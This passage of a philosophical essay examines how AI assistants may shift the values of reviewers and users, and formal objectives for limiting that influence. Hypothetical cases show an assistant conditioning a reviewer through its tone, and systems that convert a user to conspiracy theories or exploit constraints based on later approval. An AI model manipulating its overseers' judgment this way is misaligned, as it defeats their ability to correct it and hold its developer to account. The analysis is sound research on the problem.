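Habermas makes an exception for treating disease, because we can assume that the future person would agree to it.

Herissone-Kelly (2012), in *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*, separates the claim about authorship from the claim about equality and describes several objections to the claim about authorship. One is that genes don't fix a life, since someone whose parents gave her a talent for athletics may choose not to develop it. Michael Sandel, a philosopher who also opposes genetic enhancement, points out that nobody chooses their own genes, so parents who choose them aren't taking that choice away from the child. The bioethicist John Harris argues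 that parents and teachers influence us so heavily that, if influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would ever have been autonomous.

In reply to the first objection, Wienmeister says that Habermas is concerned with how people understand themselves, which doesn't depend on exactly how much genes determine. She concedes that the book is ambiguous, since Habermas calls chance a necessary condition of being oneself but says elsewhere that people who know someone designed them won't necessarily feel alienated. Habermas's reply to Harris is the fourth step, that people can answer their upbringing. This is only partly convincing, because a strict enough upbringing can leave someone unable to question it. But being able to answer an influence does make it easier to accept, and this isn't specific to genes.

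Herissone-Kelly offers a different defence, suggesting that an action is fully mine only if it comes from capacities that neither I nor anyone else has wholly chosen. Part of the point of many actions is that I perform them myself. Someone who covers a mile in four minutes with motors strapped to his legs has missed the point of the attempt, and Herissone-Kelly feels that someone who could do it only because of edited genes would have missed it too. He admits that this looks paradoxical.

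An overseer's approval seems to be an action of this kind. A hospital requires a doctor's signature because it wants her judgment, which a machine that moved her pen would not provide. If an assistant had produced her readiness to sign, the signature might be worth little more than one made by that machine. This goes beyond Herissone-Kelly's argument, and his principle applies only to capacities that a human being has wholly chosen. An assistant is unlikely to control an overseer's judgment so completely, and perhaps no human being intended the effect.

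### What people lose when they can't hold each other to account

Stephen Darwall's account of accountability helps explain the fifth step. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall imagines someone standing on a man's foot. The man could point out that pain is bad, which gives anyone a reason to end it. Or he could demand that the other person move. In doing so, he claims the authority to make the demand and to hold the other person responsible for complying. He also assumes that the other person can see the demand as justified and hold himself to it. A threat might also get the foot moved, but the man could make one without claiming or assuming any of this. Darwall thinks people have this authority over one another as equal members of a moral community.

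Suppose a patient complains to the company that its assistant hid his odds of recovery, and the company answers that experienced reviewers approve of such replies. If the reviewers reached that view themselves, the patient has a real justification to examine and dispute. If the assistant led them to it, the company is defending its product by a standard the product helped create. The patient can still complain and get an answer, but the reviewers' approval no longer gives him an independent reason to accept it.

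The reviewer also becomes less able to hold the company to account. In January she would have demanded that the company justify the softened replies. In June it doesn't occur to her to ask, so the company has satisfied her without justifying anything. Her ratings also shape the assistant, but influencing how an assistant writes is different from holding its developer to account, and the company decides how much her ratings count.

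### From genes to AI systems

Habermas did not make this argument about AI. His contrast between genes and upbringing seems to place AI's influence with upbringing, the less troubling of the two, because people can respond in a conversation and often undo its effects.

| | Parents choose a child's genes | Parents raise a child | A reviewer works with an AI assistant for months |
|---|---|---|---|
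| Can the person answer? | She can reproach her parents, but only after the fact | More and more as she grows up | She can answer the assistant at any time and complain to the developer |
| Can the person undo the effect? | No | Partly | Often, if she notices it and wants to |
| Where does she get the standard by which she would complain? | Mostly from her upbringing and other people | Partly from her parents and partly from others | Partly from the assistant, if it has changed her values |

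The bottom row shows how AI influence could be worse than gene editing. A girl whose parents chose her height can still conclude by ordinary standards that they did wrong, because their choice didn't affect her conscience. But an assistant could affect the standard the reviewer would use to judge complaints against it or its developer. The reviewer would still be free to complain to either of them, but she might no longer think there was anything to complain about. The effect might then last even if she could easily reverse it, because she wouldn't want to.

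This inference from Habermas depends on two factual premises, that the system's influence reaches people's values and that people have few other sources that could correct it. A grown child can criticise her parents partly because she has known teachers and friends who live differently. The reviewer gets summaries, drafts and answers from one assistant at work, but outside work she talks to people who have never used it. She would find it harder to correct the assistant's influence if her colleagues, friends and newspapers all relied on it too. The argument is therefore much stronger against a system that mediates most of what people read and say than against one they use for a single task.

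The two cases also differ in intention. The child in Habermas's example may be troubled that somebody meant her to be a certain way, whereas nobody meant the reviewer to care less about frankness. But if the company discovers this effect and keeps the assistant unchanged because approval has risen, it has made a choice about the reviewer's values.

Habermas had long distinguished norms on which everyone might agree from preferences about how to live, and had declined to judge those preferences. *Ruptured formalism*, a review of the book in *Radical Philosophy*, argues that he has to give this up because his case against genetic design relies on how human beings understand themselves. This problem may be more serious for AI than for genes. If that self-understanding is one more value, an AI system could change it too, and people who didn't mind whether someone had designed their values might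 not feel that they had lost any equality.

Habermas answers, as Wienmeister explains, that this self-understanding is a condition for having moral practices at all. People who stopped seeing themselves and others as responsible authors of their lives would lose the basis for making moral demands, so they couldn't use a moral argument to justify the change. If he is right, overseers have a minimum standard that no later approval could overturn. It would rule out a system that left people unable to demand or give justifications. It wouldn't settle whether the reviewer should put frankness or comfort first, since people with either priority can hold one another to account.

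### Variation, evolution and wider choice

Human beings differ, and the species is still evolving. Wienmeister discusses Nicolae Morar's objection that biology finds no genetic make-up that all humans and only humans share. Human nature takes thousands of years to change, which is stable enough for overseeing AI, given that the reviewer's ratings changed in five months. Variation among people is a bigger problem. Some patients want to hear every number and others want to hear none, and a majority preference doesn't show that the minority is mistaken. Habermas's version avoids this problem because it doesn't say which traits people should have. Others, including the economist Robin Hanson, are more willing to let values change.

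A different objection is that the origin of our shared values gives them no authority. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were right. Sharon Street, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), uses this point against people who, like Lewis, believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If selection had no connection with those truths, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. A defender of such truths could answer that selection favoured ancestors who grasped them. Street replies that the attitudes' effects on survival and reproduction are a better scientific explanation. Caring for one's children, for example, leads to more surviving descendants whether or not it is objectively good.

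Lewis anticipated a version of this. He imagines an opponent who dismisses the Tao as a reflection of our ancestors' farming life, and replies that explaining things away has to stop somewhere. A critic who explained away every value would also lose the value of knowledge, and with it any reason to care whether the criticism was true. This shows that we can't debunk everything at once, but not that traditional morality is the right place to stop. Carlsmith, who leans against objective values, thinks the strongest objection to them is that we seem to have no way of knowing about them. He adds that similar problems arise for mathematics and consciousness, so the objection may be less damaging than it looks.

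The debunking argument doesn't support the assistant's influence either. If a value gains no authority from having originated in natural selection, it also gains none from having originated in training that rewarded approval. The reviewer would have to defend her view of frankness with reasons, wherever it came from. Habermas can accept this, because he doesn't think chance deserves respect for its own sake. As Wienmeister presents him, he values it because it lets people see one another as free and equal.

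Some changes also widen people's choices. An assistant might teach the reviewer to phrase hard news both frankly and kindly. Habermas's exception for treatment suggests why this seems acceptable, since the January reviewer would presumably have agreed to it. Sandel warns that more control can bring more blame. In an example that Herissone-Kelly quotes, a coach who now blames a basketball player for being out of position might one day blame him for being too short. An assistant might also add one ability and weaken another. If the reviewer became better at comforting patients but could no longer understand why anyone would want to know the odds, it would be hard to say her choices had simply widened. A rough test is whether she can still argue for frankness in terms its defenders would recognise.

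### Accountability and the power to sanction

People can be entitled to a justification but have no way to make anyone respond. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences matters even more with AI, because a language model can easily produce a polite justification for almost anything. If the company faced no consequences, the patient who complained could keep receiving fluent explanations while the company changed nothing.

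Sanctions aren't enough either. On Darwall's account, a threat gives someone a reason to avoid the punishment but no reason to think the demand is justified. A company that feared fines might train its assistant to avoid complaints, and the assistant could do that by making patients less inclined to complain.

It is unclear how to sanction an AI agent. A developer can retrain it or switch it off, but it is doubtful that this holds the agent responsible in Darwall's sense, which requires the agent to recognise a demand as justified and hold itself to it. Recent work therefore tends to look for the people behind the agent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* claims that an agent's authority remains traceable to people or institutions, to whom complaints can then be directed. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), define accountability as answerability and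 say that it requires a recognised authority, the ability to question whoever holds power, and limits on that power.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when ordinary users approve an agent's actions as it runs, which is the blurring of use and oversight that Mitchell and colleagues describe. If the agent causes harm, its provider can point out that the user agreed to each step. How much that agreement should count depends on whether the user had the time and information to judge, and on whether the agent had changed the standard she judged by.

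In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars. The chatbot had misled Moffatt about the airline's rules, but it had not changed his view of what the airline owed him, and the tribunal had not learned its standard of fairness from the chatbot. If months of conversation with the chatbot had convinced Moffatt that it was fair to refuse him the discount, he would have had no wish to bring a claim, even though he would still have had the legal right to do so.

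## Using people's values before or without the AI system

If a shared human nature doesn't determine whether the assistant should be frank or comforting, the reviewer's own earlier ratings might. Nothing the assistant did after January could change her January ratings, and the company could keep judging the assistant by them, whatever she thought in June.

People also often start using an AI system to serve aims they already have. If Alice uses an assistant to help her eat healthily and it talks her out of doing so, it has arguably failed at the job she gave it. Her earlier values are specific and her own, and the assistant can't change what they were. The values she would have developed without the assistant are also outside its control, and using them as the standard allows for her changing her mind. A developer who uses either standard doesn't have to decide which values are objectively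 right.

Carroll and colleagues express these ideas as four objectives for an AI system. All four use their model of a person whose cognitive state θ can change. The objectives differ in which θ they use to score the system's actions or in what influence they allow.

### Scoring every step by the starting values

The initial reward objective scores every step by θ₀, the person's cognitive state at the start:

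U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

A system is no longer rewarded just for making someone easier to please. If Bob starts with his ordinary views, the best policy never shows him conspiracy theories. A developer would be using roughly this objective if it learned a user's preferences once and then trained a chatbot to satisfy them over long simulated conversations.

But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective favours exposing him to conspiracy theories at every step. If he then recovered by chance, the best policy under that objective would be to convert him again, even though he would now want to be left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and it affects one person rather than a whole society. Asking Bob again every few months might not free him, because he would sincerely repeat the views the system had reinforced.

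Lock-in can also stop people from discovering what they like. In the soup-making game, suppose the player starts out caring only about deliveries but would come to prefer a different way of working after carrying a single onion. Judged by the player's starting values, this change is a loss, so the robot has an incentive to block the onions. Under the real-time objective, it had the opposite incentive.

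### The poet who gets what he wanted

An AI system that optimizes the initial reward objective may still change people's values. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if this won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will come to dislike a poet's life.

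The best policy under his starting values is for the assistant to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as the objective runs. Each step of this life scores −10 under his new values, for a total of −200 after twenty steps. The objective does not count these scores, so the best policy would be the same if each step scored −1,000.

The assistant changes the man's values because the life his old values rank highest changes whoever lives it. The assistant gains nothing from the change itself, and the scoring rule stays fixed as his values change.

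A defender of the objective could say that he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, so he got what he wanted. People train as surgeons with a similar attitude, and one miserable year doesn't show that they were wrong to start. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks his later unhappiness settles the matter, but it is less convincing as a defence of encouraging him forever. A friend who had talked him into poetry would presumably start listening to his complaints after a few years, whereas under this objective no amount of unhappiness would count as a reason to stop.

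### Scoring by the values a person would have had

The natural shifts objective lets the standard develop as the person would have developed without the system:

U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ), where t again runs from 0 to H − 1.

At each step, it averages the scores from every cognitive state the person could have been in if the system had done nothing, weighted by each state's probability. Suppose a softened reply scores −10 by the reviewer's frankness-first values and +10 by her comfort-first values. If there was a 20% chance that she would have put comfort first by June anyway, a softened reply in June scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6. If experience and conversations with colleagues would have raised that chance to 70%, it scores +4. Any further change that the assistant causes doesn't affect these weights.

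This objective also helps Bob if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. If left alone, he would return to his original views after one step, so each exposure from the second step on scores −100.

This objective doesn't help in the poet example, though. Without the assistant he would never have become a poet and would have kept his ambition, so the objective still scores his life by that ambition. It fails in a similar way in the clickbait example. A user who had seen only ordinary news would still trust the recommender, so the objective scores the tenth piece of clickbait as highly as the first, even though the actual user has lost that trust by then. The best policy under this objective therefore shows only clickbait.

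Carroll and colleagues add that using this objective means giving up on helping people improve beyond what they would have managed alone. If a pupil would have gone on disliking mathematics without her AI tutor, the tutor is judged by the standards of someone who dislikes mathematics.

### Forbidding influence altogether

The constrained real-time objective goes back to scoring each step by the person's values at that step, but it allows only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been:

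maximise Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), subject to P(θ₀, …, θ at the last step | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ at the last step | inaction).

This constraint rules out converting Bob and encouraging the poet, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues compare, it leaves inaction as the only policy. Since θ includes beliefs, even telling the reviewer the true number of patients who ask for their odds could break the constraint. The constraint also forbids the system from preventing harmful changes that would happen without it. For example, the system could not help someone avoid a gambling addiction he would otherwise develop, because the help would make him different from who he would have become without the system.

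### Requiring every possible self to agree

The fourth objective, ParetoUD, allows influence when no version of the person objects to the result. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that a policy π would be expected to earn if θ judged every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach.

Inaction always passes. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that is Pareto efficient, so no other passing policy is at least as good by every θ and better by at least one. Carroll and colleagues took the test from game theory, where a deal should leave no party worse off than staying out of it. They also describe it as a generalisation of the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, under which people must approve of a nudge both before and after it.

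Under ParetoUD, each self only compares policies with inaction on its own scale. This avoids weighing one self's points against another's, so neither Bob could gain by multiplying all his scores by a hundred.

In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Suppose a policy exposes him to conspiracy theories k times in H steps. By his original values, it scores 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k. Inaction scores 10H, so the policy is at least as good only if k = 0. By his new values, each exposure scores 200 points more than inaction, but this gain can't offset the loss by his original values. A policy that exposes him at random also fails, by the same calculation with k as the expected number of exposures.

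Diana's case has the same numbers, so ParetoUD also forbids her AI trainer from ever nudging her. Anyone who agrees with the energised Diana will think this too cautious. The rule probably becomes stricter as a system gets better at changing people, because each additional self the person could become also has a veto.

ParetoUD doesn't always lead to inaction. Taylor, another of the paper's invented people, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career. But the rule provides no way to choose between them, so Taylor's career could depend on how the developer's software breaks ties.

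ParetoUD can also allow influence that looks harmful. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original values. By his anxious values, drinking two units scores −5, but drinking one would score even lower. Charlie would therefore prefer this policy to inaction under either set of values, so ParetoUD allows it, even though the score he gives his own life falls from −1 to −5.

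Carroll and colleagues call this outcome hard to assess. It arises because each of Charlie's selves compares drinking more with drinking less and treats its own level of anxiety as given. They acknowledge that their model can only indirectly represent people's preferences about being influenced, and suggest letting people score the change from one set of values to another. Charlie could then object to becoming anxious as well as to drinking too little.

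The best policies under the four objectives differ across these examples:

| Objective | Bob, starting with ordinary views | The poet | A trusting news reader | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Always show clickbait | Make him anxious |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Always show clickbait | Make him anxious |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news | Leave him alone |
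| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show ordinary news | Make him anxious |

### Limiting how far values can move

Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They regard influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and propose to limit it. Their system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints. One of these, bounded influence, compares the preferences we would expect the person to have under the system's policy π with those we would expect under a baseline policy π₀:

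Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]).

Here E means the expected value and d is a measure of distance. The constraint has two parts:

- Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every step, which caps the gap at any one time;
- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, which sets a total budget for the whole period.

Suppose we could measure how much weight the reviewer gives to frankness on a scale from 0 to 100, and the company set a cap of 10 and a budget of 30. These figures are invented:

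| Month | Expected weight without the assistant | Expected weight with the assistant | Gap | Budget used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| February | 79 | 76 | 3 | 3 |
| March | 78 | 72 | 6 | 9 |
| April | 77 | 68 | 9 | 18 |
| May | 76 | 64 | 12 | 30 |
| June | 75 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

The assistant exceeds the cap in May and the budget in June. By June she has moved 20 points, but only 15 of them count against the assistant under the constraint, because she would have moved 5 points without the assistant.

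A small, steady gap of 4 points would never break the cap, but it would exceed the budget in its eighth month, so the budget helps against slow erosion. However, a tutor who left a pupil permanently fonder of mathematics would also exceed the budget eventually, so it makes sense only for a fixed period.

The cap as written limits the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. The gap could jump from 0 to 10 in one month and still satisfy the cap. A company worried about speed could also limit how much the gap grows each month. With a monthly limit of 2 points, the assistant in the table would already have failed in February.

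Expected values can also hide large changes. If a company estimated the gap from an average over all its reviewers, and the assistant moved 2% of them by 50 points and the rest not at all, the average would move by only 1 point. In the experiment by Williams and Carroll, language models learned to single out vulnerable users who made up the same 2% share. A company would need to check the most affected people separately.

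### Bad starting points and systems meant to teach

Earlier values can be worse than later ones. If the reviewer had been stricter in January about replies to patients with foreign names, a standard based on her January ratings would preserve that prejudice. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial values would encourage these patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

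A record of someone's starting values may also be less definite than it looks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined people's moral preferences about who should receive a kidney transplant. Developers usually plan to collect such preferences once, but the participants' preferences changed over time, and the study found evidence that the mechanism differed between participants. The company could therefore be holding its assistant to a standard the reviewer never had, if some of her January ratings were noise, or to a view she was already giving up for good reasons.

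Some systems are meant to change people. A pupil uses a tutor to learn mathematics and perhaps to enjoy it, and a patient goes to therapy hoping to change how he thinks. For these systems, Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a different baseline, such as a human tutor. If a pupil's liking for mathematics would be 40 without any tutor, 60 with a human tutor and 65 with an AI tutor, the AI tutor is 25 points from the first baseline but only 5 from the second. This seems a sensible way to permit teaching, but whoever picks the baseline largely decides which changes count as influence, and an AI company would have an interest in picking one that makes its system's influence look small.

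### What "without the AI system" means

The phrase "what she would have valued without the assistant" doesn't specify what the reviewer would have used instead. She might have written her own summaries, asked a colleague who preferred comfort to frankness, or used a competitor's assistant, and each would have affected her differently. Even in the otherwise simple clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to decide what counted as inaction. They chose ordinary news because a simpler recommender, based on upvotes, would probably show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary, and it means their baseline still includes an algorithm.

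It gets harder to identify what the reviewer values apart from AI's influence as AI spreads. In 2026 we can still imagine her doing her job without an assistant while the rest of her life stays the same. But if her colleagues, her doctor and the journalists she reads all rely on AI systems, taking away her assistant removes only a small part of AI's influence on her. To remove all of it, we would have to imagine a different society, and there may be no fact about what she would have valued there. And someone who has talked to AI systems since early childhood has no adult values from before AI that we could use instead.

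Comparing people with other current users avoids the need to imagine a society without the AI system, but it can hide gradual change. Suppose a company allowed its assistant to shift reviewers' ratings by up to 5 points a year, measured against the previous year's reviewers. The company could stay within that limit every year, yet after ten years the ratings could be 50 points from those of the first reviewers. Keeping the first year's ratings for comparison would reveal this, although they would become less relevant as medicine and patients changed.

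A rough baseline can be good enough for a limit. Suppose the company can't tell whether reviewers without the assistant would now give frankness a weight of 70 or 80. If reviewers who use it give 30, the gap is at least 40, far above a cap of 10. If they give 72, the gap could be 2 or 8, so the company can't tell how much the assistant has changed them, but either gap is within the cap. Comparisons between different uses of AI can serve a similar purpose. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the share of people who preferred to discuss personal matters with a human fell over a month by 10.3 percentage points among those assigned personal conversations with an AI, and by 1.5 points among those assigned other topics. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers should be more careful about influence when the baseline is especially hard to define, which in this scheme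 would mean a lower cap.

Slowing a change also has some value even if nobody knows whether the change is good. If the reviewer's priorities shift over three years instead of five months, she has more time to hear from patients and from colleagues who disagree with her, and the company has more time to notice the shift. But a limit on the size and speed of change restricts the loss of a prejudice as much as the loss of a principle. To let her lose prejudices more freely than principles, the company would need a reason that neither her January values nor the baseline can provide.

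## Using what people would endorse on reflection

Careful thought could supply that reason. Suppose the company shows the reviewer pairs of nearly identical replies and points out that in January she marked down the ones addressed to patients with foreign names. She would probably be embarrassed and want to correct those ratings. If the company also showed her how her insistence on frankness had affected patients, she might keep it or add an exception or two. Reflective endorsement would then distinguish her prejudice from her principle by her own judgment.

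People already correct themselves in this way. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives several examples. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Betty is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and would drop it if she realised this. Denny is about to buy a grand piano instead of giving the money to a malaria charity, though he would choose the charity if he vividly imagined the lives at stake. Harriet has a sadistic desire to see a colleague fail, and wishes she didn't.

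Alfred only needs to learn a fact. The others have conflicting attitudes, and we need an account of which ones should give way.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of the will in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* summarises its terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that actually leads them to act. A second-order volition is a wish for a certain desire to be one's will.

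People can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. *Frankfurt's Theory* describes Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She might want to crave drugs so that she understands her patients, but not want to take any.

Frankfurt contrasts an unwilling addict with someone he calls a wanton. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. If he takes the drug, he can say that the craving moved him against his will. The wanton may feel the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. For Frankfurt, people have free will when they can act on the desire they want to act on.

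Suppose the reviewer approves softened replies in June partly because the assistant thanks her for approving them, and she dislikes being swayed by thanks. The company could discount those ratings without imposing anyone else's values on her. But if she is pleased to have become gentler, the company has no reason to discount them under Frankfurt's account.

### Better-informed advisors

Second-order desires can rest on mistakes too, so other philosophers appeal to what a better-informed version of the person would want. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his body and situation and reasons perfectly, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. In "Facts and Values", published the same year, Railton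 defines a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning.

Michael Smith gives a similar definition of a reason for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his definition, I have reason to do what I would want myself to do in my actual circumstances if I were fully rational. Being fully rational requires having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones and deliberating correctly, which for Smith includes revising my desires until they fit together and support one another. He also thinks all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in a given situation. If he is right, the reviewer, the patient and the developer would share a standard. Railton's definition doesn't include this claim, so it allows an ideal reviewer and an ideal patient to disagree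 permanently.

Both philosophers ask what the ideal self would advise, which can differ from what the ideal self would do. In a case Smith discusses, a man who has just lost a squash match wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But as he is, he would lose control if he went near his opponent, so his fully rational self would advise him to stay away. Likewise, an ideal reviewer who knew each patient's history might need no rules. But she might advise the actual reviewer, who has two minutes per reply, to insist that every reply state the odds.

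### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to humanity as a whole in search of a goal for a superintelligent AI, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presented the proposal as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into the AI.

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. The coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind is what people would want under these conditions:

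- They know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They think faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simple method after another week's thought.
- They are more the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his wish once the hatred faded, the killing is not part of his volition.
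- They have grown up further together, so that the prediction includes how they would influence one another.
- Their predicted wishes converge and agree with one another enough to act on.
- They approve of the method of prediction itself, which they may revise or replace.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust such a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable the person's volition is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. Distance is how hard the prediction would be to explain to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, while at a long distance they couldn't understand it.

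He thinks the predicted wishes of our distant future selves should justify forbidding something more easily than requiring it. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our incomprehensibly advanced future selves would treasure cheesecake. In his view, this might not justify urging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecake they have.

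Nobody knows how to carry out this extrapolation, and Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that parts of it were already obsolete. His more modest advice for ordinary life is that people trying to help a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they predict badly and are too ready to interfere for someone's own good. By this advice, if a reviewer had heard the company's arguments and still disagreed, the company couldn't overrule her by claiming that an ideal version of her would agree.

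### Three kinds of approval

"She would endorse the change" can mean three things, and discussions of reflection often run them together:

- Prior approval: she would have accepted the change before it happened.
- Later approval: she accepts it now that it has happened.
- Idealised approval: a better-informed and more careful version of her would accept it.

Suppose two reviewers at the company, Maria and Helen, both reject most softened replies in January and approve most of them by June. Maria spent the spring interviewing patients, many of whom told her that they couldn't take in a number on the day of bad news and were glad to discuss it later. She weighed this against her reasons for frankness and changed her mind, though she still rejects softened replies to patients who must choose a treatment that week. Helen interviewed nobody. Her assistant was warm and quick after she approved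 a softened reply, and curt and slow after she rejected one. Frank replies now feel cruel to her, and she approves softened ones even for patients with an urgent choice to make. She has no false beliefs about what happens to those patients.

Both pass the test of later approval, because each sincerely says she has become wiser. Helen may be more certain because she has met fewer complications.

Prior approval depends on what we would have asked them in January. If we had asked whether they wanted to end up approving softened replies, both would have said no, and Maria's good reasons would not have counted. If we had asked whether they would accept being changed by interviews with patients or by an assistant's tone, both would probably have accepted the interviews and refused the tone. The second question gives a more plausible result, but only because it is about how the change happens.

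Requiring prior approval can also block moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. He expects that even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to such marriages.

Idealised approval does better with Maria, since she would change few of her judgments if she knew more. Helen's case is less simple. A fully informed Helen would know what Maria's patients said, so she might support many of the softened replies for Maria's reasons. Her June ratings of those replies would then be right, even though the assistant's tone had produced them. She would also know vividly what happened to patients who chose a treatment without knowing their odds. If we start from the January Helen, she would presumably reject the replies that left patients in that position. The June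 Helen might learn all this, including how the assistant had trained her, and still feel that comfort matters more.

| | Maria, whom patients persuaded | Helen, whom the assistant conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of the result | No | No |
| Prior approval of the method | Probably | No |
| Later approval | Yes | Yes |
| Idealised approval, starting from January | Probably | Only of some softened replies |
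| Idealised approval, starting from June | Probably | Unclear |

So the company would have to decide which Helen to idealise. The choice would matter only if the two starting points led to different answers. In that case, idealising the June Helen could preserve the changes the assistant had made to her values.

### What happens when a system is scored this way

Carroll and colleagues include an objective based on later approval in their formal model. The final reward objective scores every step by θ_H, the person's cognitive state after the last step:

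U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

People often judge best in hindsight, which is the reason for scoring a system's actions by the person's later views. But a system that can change the person can also change the score he gives it. Suppose Bob has his ordinary views and the system acts only once. If it shows him a conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives that step 100 points, compared with 10 if it leaves him alone. The system therefore does best by converting him even at a horizon of one step, where a system using the real-time objective would leave him alone.

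Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard RLHF, because raters judge a reply only after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Their privileged reward objective replaces θ_H with θ\*, a single set of values that the developer considers correct:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ\*), summed over the same steps.

Carroll and colleagues give CEV as an example of this approach. If θ\* stands for Bob's original values, the AI no longer gains any reward by converting him, but someone must first decide what θ\* is. For Diana and her AI trainer, the nudges are right if θ\* is the energised Diana's values and wrong if it is the tired Diana's. Reflection is one way to choose between them, so flaws in the reflection would carry over into the objective.

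Carroll and colleagues add that a system can still influence people away from θ\*, as the assistant does when it serves the poet's starting ambition. Railton could reply that a fully informed advisor would know how miserable the poet would become and take this into account. That is a good reason not to equate θ\* with the starting ambition. But the developer would still need to know how the advisor would weigh the ambition against the misery.

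Kanwal and Tran use reflection as a limit on what a system may do, not as its goal. Their reflective-endorsement constraint is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is the whole history of the interaction, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, and ε is the dissatisfaction the developer will tolerate. D is high when the person, looking back, would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.

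Despite its name, this is a test of later approval. Nothing in the formula makes the final person better informed or more careful than they happen to be. We can see the effect on Bob if we measure D as the number of points by which he would prefer the best alternative history. The following figures cover ten steps:

| What the system does | Who judges at the end | Score of what happened | Best available score | Dissatisfaction, D |
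|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposes Bob | Original Bob | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Exposes Bob every time | Converted Bob | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Exposes Bob nine times, then stops | Original Bob | −890 | 100 | 990 |

A system fully satisfies the constraint if it leaves Bob alone or converts him permanently. Only the system that lets him recover fails, because he can then regret what happened. A system that had already exposed Bob nine times could satisfy the constraint by exposing him once more.

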